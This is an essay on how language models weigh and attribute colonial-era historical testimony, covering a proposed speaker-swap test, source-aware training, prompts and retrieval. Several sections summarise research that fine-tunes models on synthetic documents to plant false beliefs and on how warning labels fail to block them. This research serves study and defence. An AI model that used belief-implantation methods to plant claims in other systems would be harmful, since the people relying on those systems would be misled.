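| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 11.5 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −13.1 |

In five of the six models, a good forecasting record added 18 to 30 points to the rating of a natural explanation and less than 6 to that of a spiritual one. The record may have mattered less for spiritual explanations because the models considered them too unlikely, rating them between 0 and 7 when nobody vouched for them. To check, Guan told the models that they had lived all their lives in a village where everyone knew that spirits existed. Those ratings rose to between 26 and 63. The difference in how much the record added remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen.

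The last two columns matter more to a historian. In them, the explanation is ordinary, such as goat pens, and the forecaster's record is the same. But when he credited a river spirit for his skill, the models rated him 5 to 18 points less trustworthy. GPT-5 rated him slightly below the man who had been right only half the time.

Some of that discount is defensible, because a man who credits a spirit gives nobody a way to check his method. Haiku and Qwen applied about the same discount when he credited "an intuitive sense" of the river. But reading a post in the water doesn't qualify anyone to explain a fever either, and most of the models gave plenty of credit to the man who read one.

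A model that did this with colonial testimony could throw away good evidence. Suppose a witness in 1886 said that soldiers had burned a shrine, that the river spirit was angry, and that people had refused to trade as a result. A model doesn't have to accept that the spirit was angry, but if the witness saw the fire, belief in the spirit is no reason to doubt that the shrine burned. The witness is also a very good source for why people stopped trading, just as the leaders of the Santal rising were for their own belief that a god had commanded them to fight.

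A model can justifiably discount a claim when the witness's religious belief is its only basis. If the witness learned of the fire from a dream or a diviner, the testimony is very weak evidence that soldiers burned anything. Likewise, if a missionary wrote that Providence had sent a gunboat, a model should usually accept that the gunboat came and attribute the claim about Providence to the missionary. Religious language can also describe an ordinary decision. A priest who said "The spirit has closed the river" might have been announcing a ban on trade.

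Nobody knows whether models apply the same standard to Christian and local beliefs. The models in Guan's study gave claims such as "God answers prayer" average ratings of 27 to 45 when nobody vouched for them, far above the ratings for claims about the village spirits. But a general claim about God and a claim that a spirit cracked the mill wall are too different for a fair comparison. The study also used only eight events in one invented village, and none of the explanations described something the speaker had seen happen.

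### A proposed speaker-swap test

The design proposed below is meant to fill these gaps with colonial material. It would use about 120 short invented disputes, set in the nineteenth century and written with historians. With 120 items, Jhang could measure gpt-6.1-sol's 5.4-point discount for hearsay to within about 1.6 points, so that number should be enough to detect a fairly small preference for one kind of speaker.

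1. Give the model the background to a dispute and ask how likely a claim is, such as that a ferry sank before the soldiers arrived. The background should leave the answer near 50%, because a model that starts at 98% has no room to move.
2. In a new conversation, add that the consul said so. Then repeat this with a missionary, a trader and a local witness, each in a separate conversation. They should all have watched from the same landing stage, and the verb should always be "said", since "reported" and "claimed" would give some speakers an advantage.
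3. Divide the odds after the statement by the odds before it. This gives the likelihood ratio that the model has in effect assigned to the speaker.

If the consul's statement raises the model's probability for a claim from 50% to 80%, it multiplies the odds by 4. If the local witness's statement raises it from 50% to only 60%, it multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the model is giving the consul's statement about 2.7 times as much weight.

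None of the four sources has an obvious reason to lie about the ferry, so their ratios should be roughly equal. For other claims, the ratios should differ. For example, a trader's admission that traders had stopped paying duties should count for more than a chief's complaint about it. The test needs claims of both kinds, with the expected results written down in advance, because a model that ignored the sources' interests would get full marks on claims like the one about the ferry.

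A consul and a local witness differ in rank as well as origin. Adding a British sailor and a local court clerk would help separate the effects of rank and origin. If the model gives the clerk's word as much weight as the consul's, it probably favours officials in general, as did most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

The next stage would vary the number of reports and whether they are independent:

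| What the model reads | What its answer should look like |
|---|---|
| The consul's report and two labelled reprints | About the same as after one report |
| The consul's report and two rewordings by editors who cite him | About the same as after one report |
| Reports by the consul and two other people who each saw the event | Clearly more confident than after one report |
| The consul's report, two labelled reprints, and one opposing report by a local witness | About the same as after one report on each side |

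The researcher should repeat the test with ten reports, and with editors copying the local witness instead of the consul. A model that discounts copies of the consul's account but not copies of the witness's has a different fault from one that counts every copy.

For reports that are only partly independent, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula from earlier research. It works like an audit's correction for repeated answers about one event. Three reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.15 independent reports. The formula assumes numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, so it suits death tolls better than questions about who fired first.

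In separate conversations, the researcher should also ask the model which reports share a source. If it can't tell, it needs clearer labels. If it can tell but still counts the copies as separate evidence, it has the same fault that Qwen3.8-27B had with reliable sources, and may need a rule for weighing evidence or further training.

The same framework could test how models weigh religious testimony. The witness would describe the sinking in identical words each time, then thank God for surviving, thank the river spirit, or thank nobody. All three versions should change the model's estimate of what happened by the same amount.

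Finally, the researcher could try the test on a few real disputes with surviving documents. The model may recognise these and answer from memory, so the researcher should keep the results separate from those for the invented disputes. A model that weighs the invented witnesses fairly but still sides with the consul on the real disputes has probably learned his version in training.

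## Training a model to say whose account it is giving

A developer whose model keeps stating officials' claims as fact can change the training text, label where each document came from, or train the model's final answers. Researchers have tried all three, but never on colonial records, so the results below all come from work on other subjects.

One invented paragraph, from the consul's dispatch of 1886, shows what a training example looks like under each method:

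> The chiefs have closed the river to trade without cause. No palm oil has come down for three weeks. I request a gunboat.

Suppose trading firms' ledgers confirm the closure and the missing oil. Suppose also that one copy of the chiefs' petition survives, in which they blame traders who had stopped paying duties. A good answer would then attribute "without cause" to the consul and state the closure as fact.

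### Adding accounts and removing copies

The simplest change is to transcribe the petition and add it to the training text. The new example is the petition itself:

> We closed the river because the traders have paid no duties since the rains.

One copy of a petition will probably have very little effect on a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents that a language model had written to support false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Many of those claims contradicted what it had already learned, so teaching a model that the chiefs gave a reason may take far fewer documents, though probably more than one.

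A developer could generate thousands of retellings of the petition. Variety helps. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, paraphrases of a single text were enough for the model to use a claim when asked about it directly, but a wider range of documents made it much more likely to use the claim indirectly, for instance when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. However, 2,000 retellings of the petition still come from one source, and the repetition would make the chiefs' account seem better supported than it is, as a century of textbooks did for the consul's. Each retelling should therefore name the chiefs as its source and add nothing that the petition doesn't contain.

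This kind of training also made models bring up the new subject in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced the problem, as did starting each document with a fixed marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without such precautions, a model might mention the 1886 closure whenever somebody asks about palm oil.

Removing copies should weaken the consul's version. If 200 web pages repeat his claim and one document gives the chiefs' reason, removing 180 of those pages lowers the ratio from 200:1 to 20:1. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training text partly by how often each claim appears. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for a historical dispute.

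A program that keeps only the cleanest or newest copy of an account could delete the attribution, because the government reprint of 1887 begins "The Consul reports" while the website of the 2000s doesn't identify a source. A person would have to find most of the copies by hand, as in an audit of the text.

Even a perfectly balanced collection doesn't teach a model to name its sources. It might just start stating the chiefs' version as fact.

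### Who has a say over the records

The chiefs wrote their petition for the British government to read, and their descendants may be glad to see a model use it. Descendants may feel differently about a sacred history that an anthropologist recorded in 1920, even if it sits in the same archive. Copyright gives them little protection, because it has usually expired on documents this old, and where it survives it may belong to the anthropologist's heirs.

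Indigenous organisations have written their own rules. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. These principles mostly lack legal force, but they raise practical questions for a developer to settle, such as who can give permission and what the community gets in return. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition from recordings contributed by Māori speakers, and licenses the data on terms meant to keep the benefits with Māori.

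Permission to train on a document is much harder to withdraw than permission to display it. An archive can take a scan offline in an afternoon, but a developer has no reliable way to remove what a model has learned from the document without retraining it. It therefore makes sense to ask separately for permission to pretrain on the document and permission to let a model look it up. The people who answer may also disagree, since the descendants of one signatory don't speak for the descendants of the others.

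If a community refuses, the developer should leave the account out. If the community agrees to it, the model can still mention that the account exists, so that users don't assume the consul's version is the only one.

### Putting the source into the training text

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to teach a model where its facts came from by giving every document an identifier. The researchers continued pretraining a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on 100,000 short documents about invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and give the identifier of a supporting document. The fine-tuning questions came from half of the documents, and the main test used the other half.

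The results depended heavily on where the identifier went:

| Placement | The consular paragraph as a training example | Attribution on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Start of document | *Consul-1886.* The chiefs have closed the river... I request a gunboat. | Poor, and the answers got worse too |
| End of document | The chiefs have closed the river... I request a gunboat. *Consul-1886.* | Poor |
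| After every sentence | The chiefs have closed the river to trade without cause. *Consul-1886.* No palm oil has come down for three weeks. *Consul-1886.* I request a gunboat. *Consul-1886.* | Worked, but with about 80% more text to train on |
| End of document, and the model recites the rest of the document before giving the identifier | As for "end of document" | Worked, but with longer answers |

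With the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was correct for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. That is impressive given how many documents it had to choose from, but far too low for a history reference. Khalifa and colleagues think a single identifier fails because the model links it to the whole document instead of to each fact.

The test was also much easier than colonial history in one respect, because every fact appeared in only one original document, whereas the consul's claim appears in hundreds. An identifier after every sentence attaches the consul's name to both the missing oil and "without cause", so it can't teach a model which claim needs his name.

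Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers. Adding a title to the end of each document helped models cite text they had memorised, but not facts they paraphrased. The researchers therefore generated practice material that went both from document to fact and from fact to document. For the consular paragraph, this might include a question about what the dispatch of 1886 reports about the river, and another about which document supports the statement that palm oil had stopped arriving. On models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this practice raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone.

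But a supporting document isn't necessarily where a claim began. The 1930s textbook supports "the chiefs closed the river without cause", so a model could cite it correctly and never mention the consul. A better identifier for colonial material would be "School textbook, 1930s, repeating the consul's dispatch of 1886". Somebody has to work out which earlier source each document repeats.

Metadata prefixes are a cheaper method, in which a developer puts a description of the source in front of the text:

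> Source: British consulate, dispatch to London, 1886. The chiefs have closed the river to trade without cause. No palm oil has come down for three weeks. I request a gunboat.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched the average test score of one trained without addresses while using a third less text. Users could also steer the model by putting an address in the prompt. It scored 7.3 points higher on a test of common-sense questions when given the address of a trivia site than when given that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer might similarly be able to request text in the style of a petition or a dispatch.

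Prefixes don't teach a model to name its source, though. Gao and colleagues trained their model to predict the document but not the prefix, so it got no practice at inferring where a claim came from.

How detailed the label is also matters. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained metadata noticeably sped up pretraining. Speed is a different goal from attribution, but the result is a reason to avoid a label as broad as "colonial".

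Training with labels can also make a model worse when a prompt is too short to show what kind of text it came from, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial grammars. Most questions about history are short and unlabelled. Gao and colleagues end training with a stage without addresses so that the model can handle unlabelled prompts. When they kept the addresses throughout training, the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 42.7 to 28.8.

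### Trust learned from a one-sided record

If labels are used consistently, a model may also learn which ones to trust. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using labels made of random letters. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on labelled statements about who each alias stood for. Statements with one label were always right, meaning they matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the other label were always wrong.

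The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with nothing to confirm or contradict them. The model absorbed the statements more strongly when they had the reliable label. The differences were small but statistically clear, and the effect was stronger in larger models. On a more direct test, the model did even better with a label it had never seen than with the reliable one, a result that is still unexplained.

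The most worrying result for colonial history came when the labels matched accuracy only 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false statements from the trusted source more than true ones from the distrusted source. In the same way, a model could give weight to a consul's opinion of the chiefs' motives because he was usually right about shipping.

In this experiment, the model learned how well a label predicts the rest of the training text, so what it learned is only as reliable as that text. Suppose that in 100 disputes like the one over the river, textbook authors working from the dispatches followed the consul in 90 and the chiefs in 10. If independent evidence would have supported each side in 50, the consul was right half the time but appears to have been right 90% of the time. A model trained on those textbooks would learn to agree with the consul, and provenance labels could make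 this worse by showing it which accounts are his. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread errors and dominant biases can look reliable.

It isn't certain that this happens at full scale. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, invented institutions or no recognisable source, and the changes made no difference to how well the model absorbed the claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested named sources in prompts and found that bigger and newer models were no better than others at favouring reliable sources. But neither study gave a model many labelled documents to check against other text, as pretraining on labelled archives would.

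A developer who wants a model to learn how reliable different accounts are should train it on disputes that independent evidence has settled, including some settled in each side's favor. The labels should also distinguish between subjects, such as "consul, on shipping" and "consul, on the chiefs' motives".

### Warning labels

Since a false or one-sided document is still useful evidence, a developer may want to keep it and attach a warning:

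> Warning: this is the British consul's account, and the chiefs disputed it. The chiefs have closed the river to trade without cause. No palm oil has come down for three weeks. I request a gunboat.

A good model will easily understand a warning on a document pasted into its prompt, but the warning may work less well when the model is trained on the document. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were false. Both versions reduced belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The model easily spotted the notice when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

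Most colonial claims are plausible. Chiefs did sometimes close rivers, so a model's general knowledge would give it no strong reason to doubt that a chief closed one "without cause".

Slocum and colleagues found one version that worked. They trained the model on conversations that included an instruction stating that the facts were false and that the model must pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false claims as its own. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. A developer could try the conversation version by training a model to answer "as the British consul in 1886". The model might then keep the consul's opinion out of its ordinary answers, but it might also fail to learn that the river was closed.

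In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) measured the problem again with Qwen3-8B, putting long, forceful warnings before and after each document. One set of documents claimed that Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Across four sets, the trained models recognised the claims as fictional about 9% of the time.

### Changing the update instead of the text

Penman's solution changes what the model learns from the documents without changing the documents themselves. During training, a computer calculates a gradient, a long list of adjustments that would make the model better at predicting the text. Penman built small networks, called Goggles, that alter the gradient before it changes any weights. The altered gradient changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model, which stays fixed.

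1. **Write the target answers.** Penman put a document in the original model's prompt, along with a note that its content was fictional, and recorded the model's answers to questions about it. A typical answer would describe a made-up polymer and add that it doesn't exist.
2. **Start ordinary training.** A fresh adapter learns to predict the same documents, with no warning attached.
3. **Edit each gradient.** The Goggles read the signals passing through the adapter and add a correction, so that the adapter learns from the ordinary gradient plus the correction.
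4. **Score the result.** After a short stretch of training, the computer compares the adapted model's answers with the target answers. On unrelated questions, it compares them with the original model's answers, so that the method doesn't damage everything else.
5. **Improve the Goggles and repeat.** Penman did this with about 4,000 invented subjects and several larger sets of documents.
6. **Freeze the Goggles and use them on new documents.** This needs no target answers and no warnings. Once training is over, the Goggles come off and leave an ordinary adapter.

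The score in step 4 is the sum of two differences, and training the Goggles means making it as small as possible:

loss = difference from the target answers + difference from the original model on unrelated questions

Models trained through the Goggles treated the planted content as fictional about 91% of the time by Penman's summary figure, and between 76% and 94% on the four separate tests. Their scores on two tests of general knowledge didn't drop. Training one set of Goggles took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips, which a company and many universities can afford.

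A simpler method did at least as well on the two tests where Penman tried it, scoring 95% and 100%. It trains the model directly towards the target answers while the model learns the documents, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject. A developer with 40 disputed events should probably start with this method. Goggles would make more sense for thousands of dispatches.

Penman also trained models to name the documents' origin. The target answers attributed the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had supposedly planted them as a test. The models then rejected the planted claims 90% to 99% of the time, but they didn't always name the source. In one test, where every question involved the planted claim, 79% of the answers that rejected it also named Redwood. In another, with a mixture of questions, only 10% did. The models never named Redwood when answering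 neutral questions.

The models almost always named Redwood when asked whether the content was real, but did so much less often when they were only correcting a fact. That would be a poor habit in a history model, because most people who ask why Britain sent a gunboat won't ask whether the dispatch is reliable.

### Why "one party's account" is harder than "fiction"

The Redwood version comes closest to what colonial history needs, but it still taught the models that everything in the documents was false. The consul's paragraph needs a different treatment for each claim:

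| Claim in the dispatch | If the frame is "fiction" | If the frame is "the consul's account" |
|---|---|---|
| The chiefs closed the river | False | Fact, since the ledgers and the petition agree |
| They had no cause | False | The consul's claim, next to the chiefs' reason |
| No palm oil came down for three weeks | False | Fact, from the ledgers |
| The consul asked for a gunboat | False | Fact, since the dispatch is the request |

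A model can label a whole document "fiction" without knowing anything else, but to apply "the consul's account" correctly, it has to know what other sources contain. New evidence can also change how the model should treat the account. Receipts showing that the traders had paid their duties after all would make the chiefs' reason look much weaker, whereas a second novel about the same character doesn't make the first one any truer.

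Goggles are also hard to use in practice, because each frame needs a separate training run and an archive has thousands of record-keepers. A single general frame, such as "attribute disputed claims to whoever signed the document", might avoid this. Penman leaves it to future work to let developers set frames freely. Even with such frames, someone would have to write the target answers for step 1, which means having historians decide what is disputed in several thousand documents. That would probably cost far more than the computing.

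### Training the final answer

A developer can avoid some of this by working on the answers themselves. In the most direct version, historians write examples for the model to imitate. For "Why did Britain send a gunboat in 1886?", a good example would be:

> The chiefs had closed the river to trade, and the British consul asked for a gunboat. He reported that the chiefs had no cause to close it, but they wrote that traders had stopped paying duties.

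The training set also needs questions such as "Was the river open to trade?", answered "No, the chiefs had closed it" without naming a source. Otherwise the model will learn to attribute every answer to the consul.

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for attributing too many claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, three of them disputed. If the grader only gives a point for each disputed claim that is correctly attributed, a model that correctly attributes all ten claims gets full marks. If the grader also takes off a point for each needless attribution, that model scores 3 − 7 = −4, while one that attributes only the three disputed claims scores 3. The model should lose at least as many points for a wrong name as for a missing one, since otherwise it could raise its score by guessing.

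Both methods need somebody to say which claims deserve a source. For text in the prompt, a computer can produce a useful label automatically. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, introduced a training method called CREDIT, which takes a piece of information away and checks whether the model's answer changes. With the consular paragraph, it would work like this:

1. The developer gives the model the dispatch and asks why the river closed. The model answers that the chiefs closed it without cause, and ends with a line naming whatever it relied on.
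2. The developer asks the same question four times without the dispatch.
3. If the model gives the consul's version no more than once, the dispatch influenced the answer. If it gives that version three or four times, the dispatch didn't. Two out of four is too uncertain, and the developer drops the example.
4. The developer keeps the answer but corrects its last line, to either "Relied on: the consul's dispatch" or "Relied on: none".
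5. The model trains on the corrected examples.

Zhou and colleagues measured the results with balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits information that influenced it and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model that always or never names a source scores 0.50. On trivia questions that came with a user's suggested answer, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models scored between 0.85 and 0.90 after the training. None of eleven leading models without this training scored above 0.66. GPT-5.5, for example, credited the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had influenced the answer and in 23% of those where it hadn't.

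The correction has to be in the answer itself. When the researchers taught Qwen3-8B to admit the influence in its reasoning, which users don't see, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at chance (0.50) in the final answer. A version trained with rewards instead of corrected examples also stayed at chance. That version left out parts of the method it was based on, so it isn't good evidence against rewards in general.

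CREDIT does less well when sources conflict, as they usually do in colonial history. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, Qwen3-8B improved only from 0.64 to 0.75. The training also doesn't make a model less likely to follow the consul, only more likely to disclose that it did.

### Why a removal test can't trace pretraining

CREDIT tests the text in the prompt, so it can't show where a model's background knowledge came from. If a model learned the consul's version from 200 web pages during pretraining, it will probably repeat that version when the developer removes the dispatch. CREDIT would then teach it to write "Relied on: none". This is correct about the prompt, but a reader could easily think the model had reached an independent view, and Zhou and colleagues warn that users may misread "none" this way. For colonial history, wording such as "Relied on: no document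 in this conversation" would be safer.

Copies make the method unreliable even within a prompt. If the prompt contains both the dispatch and the government reprint, removing either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and, by the method's definition, neither had any influence. The developer should therefore remove every copy of an account at the same time.

In principle, the same test would work on pretraining. A developer would delete every document that repeats the consul's claim, retrain the model from scratch and see whether its answer changed. That might be feasible for a small research model, but hardly for a large commercial one. The identifiers that Khalifa and Huang and their colleagues used can't replace this test, because they teach a model to name a document that supports a claim, which may not be a document that shaped its answer.

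### Checking whether the training worked

A model that handles the river dispute perfectly may have memorised it. The developer should hold back whole events, because if the dispatch is in the training set and its reprint is in the test set, a good score means very little. Holding back a whole type of record-keeper is also worthwhile. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy on the outputs of software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit the user or nobody. A model trained only on dispatches might similarly write "the consul reported" about a missionary's claim. The held-back events should include some where the widely copied account came from the colonised side.

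The test should also use different kinds of tasks. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Similarly, a model could correctly answer "Whose account is this?" but not mention the consul when writing a timeline or a museum label.

For settled facts, the clearest check is to ask the model two questions about the same document, such as whether the river was closed and whether the chiefs had a good reason. The model should name the consul only in the second answer. If the name appears in both, the model has learned to attribute claims by reflex. Scoring needless attribution in an audit will catch this across many events.

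The hardest check is whether the improvement survives further training. Penman's results held up over 656 training steps, but the Goggles edited every update from the planted documents during those steps. Nobody has reported what happens when a developer removes the Goggles and then trains the model on text that states the same claim as fact. A historical model would be trained this way, since its next round of training would include the 1930s textbook. Penman cites earlier work that gives some reason for pessimism, in which models could learn to respect a warning label but further fine-tuning undid it.

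To test this, a developer could train the improved model and an untreated copy on the same ordinary text, mixed with some sentences that state the consul's claim as fact, and check every few steps how often each model attributes the claim. Suppose the improved model attributes it 80% of the time at first and 35% at the end, while the untreated copy stays at 20%. The gain from the earlier training would have shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15.

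## Using prompts and retrieval to show whose account it is

A museum or school publisher that uses a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but can change the model's instructions and the documents it reads. Both changes can improve attribution, though researchers have barely tested them on colonial records.

### Why asking for fairness does so little

The easiest instruction to write is a request to be fair. Salnikov and colleagues tried this in their test of rival national viewpoints, adding a line that asked the models for an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes. Each model gave 42 answers about events involving the United States and China, and the extra line never changed the number favouring the American viewpoint by more than two. For example, GPT-4o-mini went from 34 to 35.

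Giving the models the role of a "Chinese patriot", by contrast, easily overrode their preferences, and adding the fairness request didn't weaken the effect. GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese viewpoint in 95% of its answers with the role alone and in 98% with both.

A role specifies what kind of answer a model should write, but a request to be "unbiased" doesn't, and a model that learned the consul's version as plain fact may present that version as neutral. A museum that instructs its chatbot to answer as a proud guide to the regiment's history has therefore probably favored one side, even if unintentionally. The four models in the study are old, and newer ones may respond better to a general request.

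### Instructions that set a task

A more promising instruction is to have the model work out who made each claim, what that person stood to gain and who else supports it. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from tests on other subjects. A written rule for weighing evidence helped two Qwen models use sources' track records, and models were slightly better at telling good sources from bad when asked to rate a source first.

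*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026), the most relevant report on colonial material, describes using AI to read the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana. When the project's historians asked models to write prisoners' biographies, the drafts tended towards a story of adversity, striving and redemption, and no prompt got rid of it. The registers mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. Asking for a biography invites a plot, so asking for a list of dated claims might have worked better.

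Some models now name a claim's author without special instructions. Clifford (2026), in *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, asked several models how the "ratcheting up of violence" on cotton plantations had helped to modernise the American economy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that cotton picking per enslaved person had risen by about 400% between 1800 and 1860, purely because of violence and coercion. Claude Fable 5.1 first attributed the claim largely to a 2014 book by the historian Edward Baptist, then described Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode's challenge to it. This was only one question, about the United States, but it is a good reason to test a model without a long prompt first, since the prompt may not improve the answer.

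### A source-criticism prompt

The prompt below turns the historian's questions into instructions. Nobody has tested this exact wording.

> Answer the user's question about the past. Before you write, list the factual claims you plan to make. For each claim, note:
>
> 1. who first made it, and whether they saw the event;
> 2. what they stood to gain or lose by making it;
> 3. who else supports it without having copied it;
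> 4. whether anyone involved disputed it.
>
> Then write the answer, following these rules:
>
> - State a claim as fact if independent sources, or parties with opposed interests, agree on it.
> - Otherwise, name the person or office that made it.
> - If accounts conflict, give each one and say which has better support, if either does.
> - If the question assumes something false or disputed, say so first.
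> - If you have found no account from one of the parties, say so when it could change the reader's view.
> - If you don't know who made a claim, say that. Never guess a name, and never invent an account or a quotation.
>
> Keep the answer under 150 words. Save the list separately for checking.

Suppose somebody asks, "Why did General Dyer fire on the rioters at Amritsar in 1919?" Both answers below are illustrations, not a model's output. Without the prompt, a model might write:

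> In April 1919, General Dyer's troops fired on rioters who had gathered in Amritsar in defiance of a ban on public meetings. Dyer acted to restore order and prevent a wider rebellion. The shooting killed 379 people.

With the prompt, a good answer would be:

> The crowd that gathered in Jallianwala Bagh, an enclosed ground, on April 13, 1919, was not rioting. Three days earlier, soldiers had shot protesters in the city and rioters had killed five Europeans. Dyer banned meetings on the morning of the 13th, but a government inquiry found that officials had not announced the ban in many parts of the city. He fired without warning. Dyer told the inquiry that he could quite possibly have dispersed the crowd without firing, and he wrote that he wanted a "moral effect" across the Punjab. The official count of 379 dead drew on a list by an Indian volunteer society. The Indian National Congress estimated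 about 1,000.

The second answer is longer, but it corrects the word "rioters" and gives Dyer's motive in his own words. It also avoids treating the official death toll as a purely British figure, as a suspicious reader might, because an Indian society did much of the counting.

The weakest part of the prompt is probably the question about what somebody stood to gain. A model can always think of a motive, and if it has no evidence for one, the note is a guess. A developer should check the saved lists for such guesses, and could also run the same questions with an ordinary prompt of similar length, because any long instruction may make a model more careful.

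### Missing names and invented ones

A model may leave out a name that appears in its prompt. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models nearly 8,000 quotations from Black and white men and women. They chose authors who were about equally famous, judging by Google search results. One prompt asked who had written the quotation, and another asked only for the context in which it was written. In some trials, the prompt also listed five quotations with their authors' names, always including the quotation the model was asked about.

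Models often left out the author even then. They omitted white authors less often than Black ones, and white men least of all. GPT-5.1, for example, named Alice Walker when asked who wrote one of her quotations, but not when asked about its context. It named the equally famous author of another quotation in response to both questions.

The researchers had also told the models to answer in one sentence, which must have made omissions more common. The quotations differed too, so the names alone may not explain the gap. Still, a model answering questions about colonial history might make similar omissions, naming the British consul but citing Apollo Kaggwa, who wrote a history of Buganda, only as "local tradition". A developer who asks for very short answers should check whose names the model leaves out.

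A model told to name someone for every claim will probably get many of the names wrong. When the prompt didn't supply the authors, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet correctly identified only about a quarter of them, even when asked directly.

A model may attribute a text to a plausible but wrong author. Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, and it named Julius Streicher as the author. Streicher published the book, but Ernst Hiemer wrote it. A model could similarly credit the consul's dispatch to the government office that reprinted it.

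A model can also invent the account itself. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, asked three chatbots what the Japanese schoolgirl Setsuko S. wrote in her diary about Saipan, a Pacific island under Japanese colonial rule until 1944. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it isn't online. She spent the war in the Japanese countryside and relied on newspaper reports when she wrote about the battle for Saipan.

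Gemini Pro wrongly described her as a typist on Saipan and began its version of her diary with a line that popular websites attribute to an unidentified soldier. ChatGPT made up several lines of direct quotation. DeepSeek answered that it could find no widely known or verifiable record of the diary.

Sand argues that chatbots flatten the historical record by building answers from the most popular sources and drowning out individual voices. Setsuko's case supports this well, since most English-language pages that link Japan and Saipan are about the battle, and both invented diaries put her in it. His suspicion that invention is fundamental to how these systems work seems too strong, given that DeepSeek avoided it. Any test of a source-criticism prompt should include a few documents that don't exist or aren't online, to see whether the model reports that it can't find them.

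Giving the model the document often solves the problem. When Clifford asked Claude Fable why a Labour group won the 1898 election in West Ham, near London, it gave the standard explanation and missed the argument of his own book, which stresses a water shortage. After he gave it the book, it summarised the argument in minutes and raised a good objection that no reviewer had made.

### How to search for the other account

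Retrieval means fetching documents when somebody asks a question and giving them to the model to read. In a typical system, a program cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works well for looking up a fact but is much less reliable for finding every side of a dispute, so developers need to change several steps.

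**It helps to search in the words of the time.** *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) tested retrieval on 102,189 articles from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, published between 1950 and 1979. Early articles called a computer an *Elektronenhirn*, or "electronic brain". A search with 1970s vocabulary returned no passages from the 1950s in its top 50. Combining the vocabulary of all three decades helped, but articles from 1950 to 1954 still made up only 4.2% of the results, compared with 10.9% of the collection.

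A search for "massacre" could miss the Queensland reports that used "dispersal" to mean the same thing. Searches for specialist terms can also miss what ordinary people wrote. Readers' letters were 11% of the *Der Spiegel* articles but only 3.9% of those containing a computing term, probably because readers used everyday words. A chief's petition may share few words with a consul's dispatch about the same river, so a developer should search for the places, people and goods involved as well as the official name of the dispute.

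**Developers should search in several languages and check that the model uses the results.** *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) introduces *BordIRlines*, a dataset that pairs questions about territorial disputes with about 7,400 Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. Models' citation rates varied much more among languages with little text online than among major ones. So a model might ignore a Yoruba passage even when the system finds it. Developers should count how often each language appears in the search results and in the final citations.

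**Retrieval systems should include collections that colonised communities made or control.** Māori-language newspapers from 1842 to 1932 are searchable online. The colonial government and churches published some of them, so the language alone doesn't show whose account they give. Other communities keep their records on Mukurtu, a platform that lets them decide who can see each item. A retrieval system should follow those restrictions instead of copying everything into an open index.

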